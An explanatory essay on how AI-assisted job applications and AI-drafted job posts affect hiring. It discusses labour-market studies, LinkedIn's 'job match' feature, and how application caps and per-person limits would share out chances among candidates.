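AI lets employers waste candidates' time too. In an experiment in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), employers who were offered an AI-written first draft of a job post were 19% more likely to post a job but made no more hires. The extra postings came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and candidates spent time applying to them.

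### Who loses when applying gets cheaper

Economists disagree about how job seekers fare in the long run when applying gets easier. In Birinci, See and Wee's *Job Applications and Labor Market Flows* (2022), more applications help employers find people who fit the job. Workers leave their jobs less often, but they don't find jobs any faster.

Bagga and Mann (2026) are more pessimistic in *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring*. In their model, employers with more applicants become choosier and keep jobs open longer in the hope of finding someone better. Some workers find jobs about as quickly as before, while employers reject others repeatedly. This fits the rise in the average American unemployment spell from 3.2 months in the 1990s to 5.3 months by the late 2010s. The changes were also larger in industries where online job search was more common, though those industries may differ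 in other ways.

The models differ in what employers look for. If each job needs something different, a person the café turns down may be right for the hotel. If all employers want the same qualities, people who lack them are turned down every time, and better screening makes things worse for them.

Bagga and Mann also modelled AI, which makes applying easier and applications less informative. They estimate that the loss of information offsets roughly half the effect of easier applications, so on balance AI speeds up the earlier trends. If they are right, some of the harm from easy applications falls on people who were already struggling to find work, and an average would hide it.

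### Telling candidates that a job doesn't suit them

LinkedIn advises applicants through its "job match" feature, which uses AI to compare a member's profile with a posting before they apply. Fortune reported in February 2025 that LinkedIn meant the feature to reduce the flood of applications by steering people towards jobs where they have a good chance of a reply. LinkedIn's Rohan Rajiv told Fast Company Middle East that hiring staff spend three to five hours a day sifting applications, and that fewer than half meet the criteria. The feature became available in French in September 2026, according to Belfiore's *"Job ghosting" et candidatures IA* (2026).

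The only published result is LinkedIn's claim, reported by Fortune (2026), that job match has cut the rate at which American Premium subscribers apply to "low match" jobs by 10%. If half of a recruiter's 100 applications were poor matches and all applicants cut back this much, the recruiter would still get 95. The figure doesn't show whether those subscribers applied to better jobs instead or whether more of them found work. LinkedIn's software also decides what counts as a low match, so a wrong warning that put off a suitable candidate would look like a success.

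The warnings could therefore discourage people who already doubt themselves. But being told "you are a strong match" might reassure them, much as stating the required test score on Upwork brought in many more qualified women. LinkedIn could find out what the rating does by showing it to a random half of its members and comparing interviews for women and men, and for people with unusual careers.

Its incentives are mixed, though. It also sells Premium members the assistant that fills in applications for them, which Hutchinson describes.

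### Who gets in before the door closes?

Unlike advice, a cap takes the choice to apply away from anyone who arrives late. Suppose 100 people would apply for a job and the employer picks one at random. With a cap of 50, the first 50 people's chances double from 1% to 2%, and the other 50 have none. One person gets the job either way. The cap saves the effort of 50 applications, but the latecomers lose their chance.

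In the soft-cap experiment, hires from late applicants fell sharply under the cap, so some of the people turned away would have got the job. The cap spared others a pointless application, because employers would never have read it.

Who applies first depends largely on who gets early alerts, and AI makes applications arrive faster. On Freelancer.com after ChatGPT's release, half of all applications arrived within nine minutes of posting. The typical posting got 46 applications, up from 19, so a limit of 50 would have closed nearly half of the postings. A warehouse worker who checks their phone at the end of a shift would have found many of them already closed.

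A platform could let everyone apply for three days and then pass 50 randomly chosen applications to the employer. The warehouse worker would have the same chance as everyone else, and the employer would have less to read. But all 100 people would still have to apply, so candidates would save no effort.

A job-matching system could instead limit how many applications each person sends. This treats rich and poor alike, and nobody has to hurry to apply. However, someone with a 10% chance at each job has an 88% chance of getting at least one offer from 20 applications, while someone with a 2% chance at each job has only a 33% chance. Without the limit, the second person could make up for the low odds by applying to 100 jobs. Some people have low odds because employers discriminate against them, and they would lose the most from the limit.
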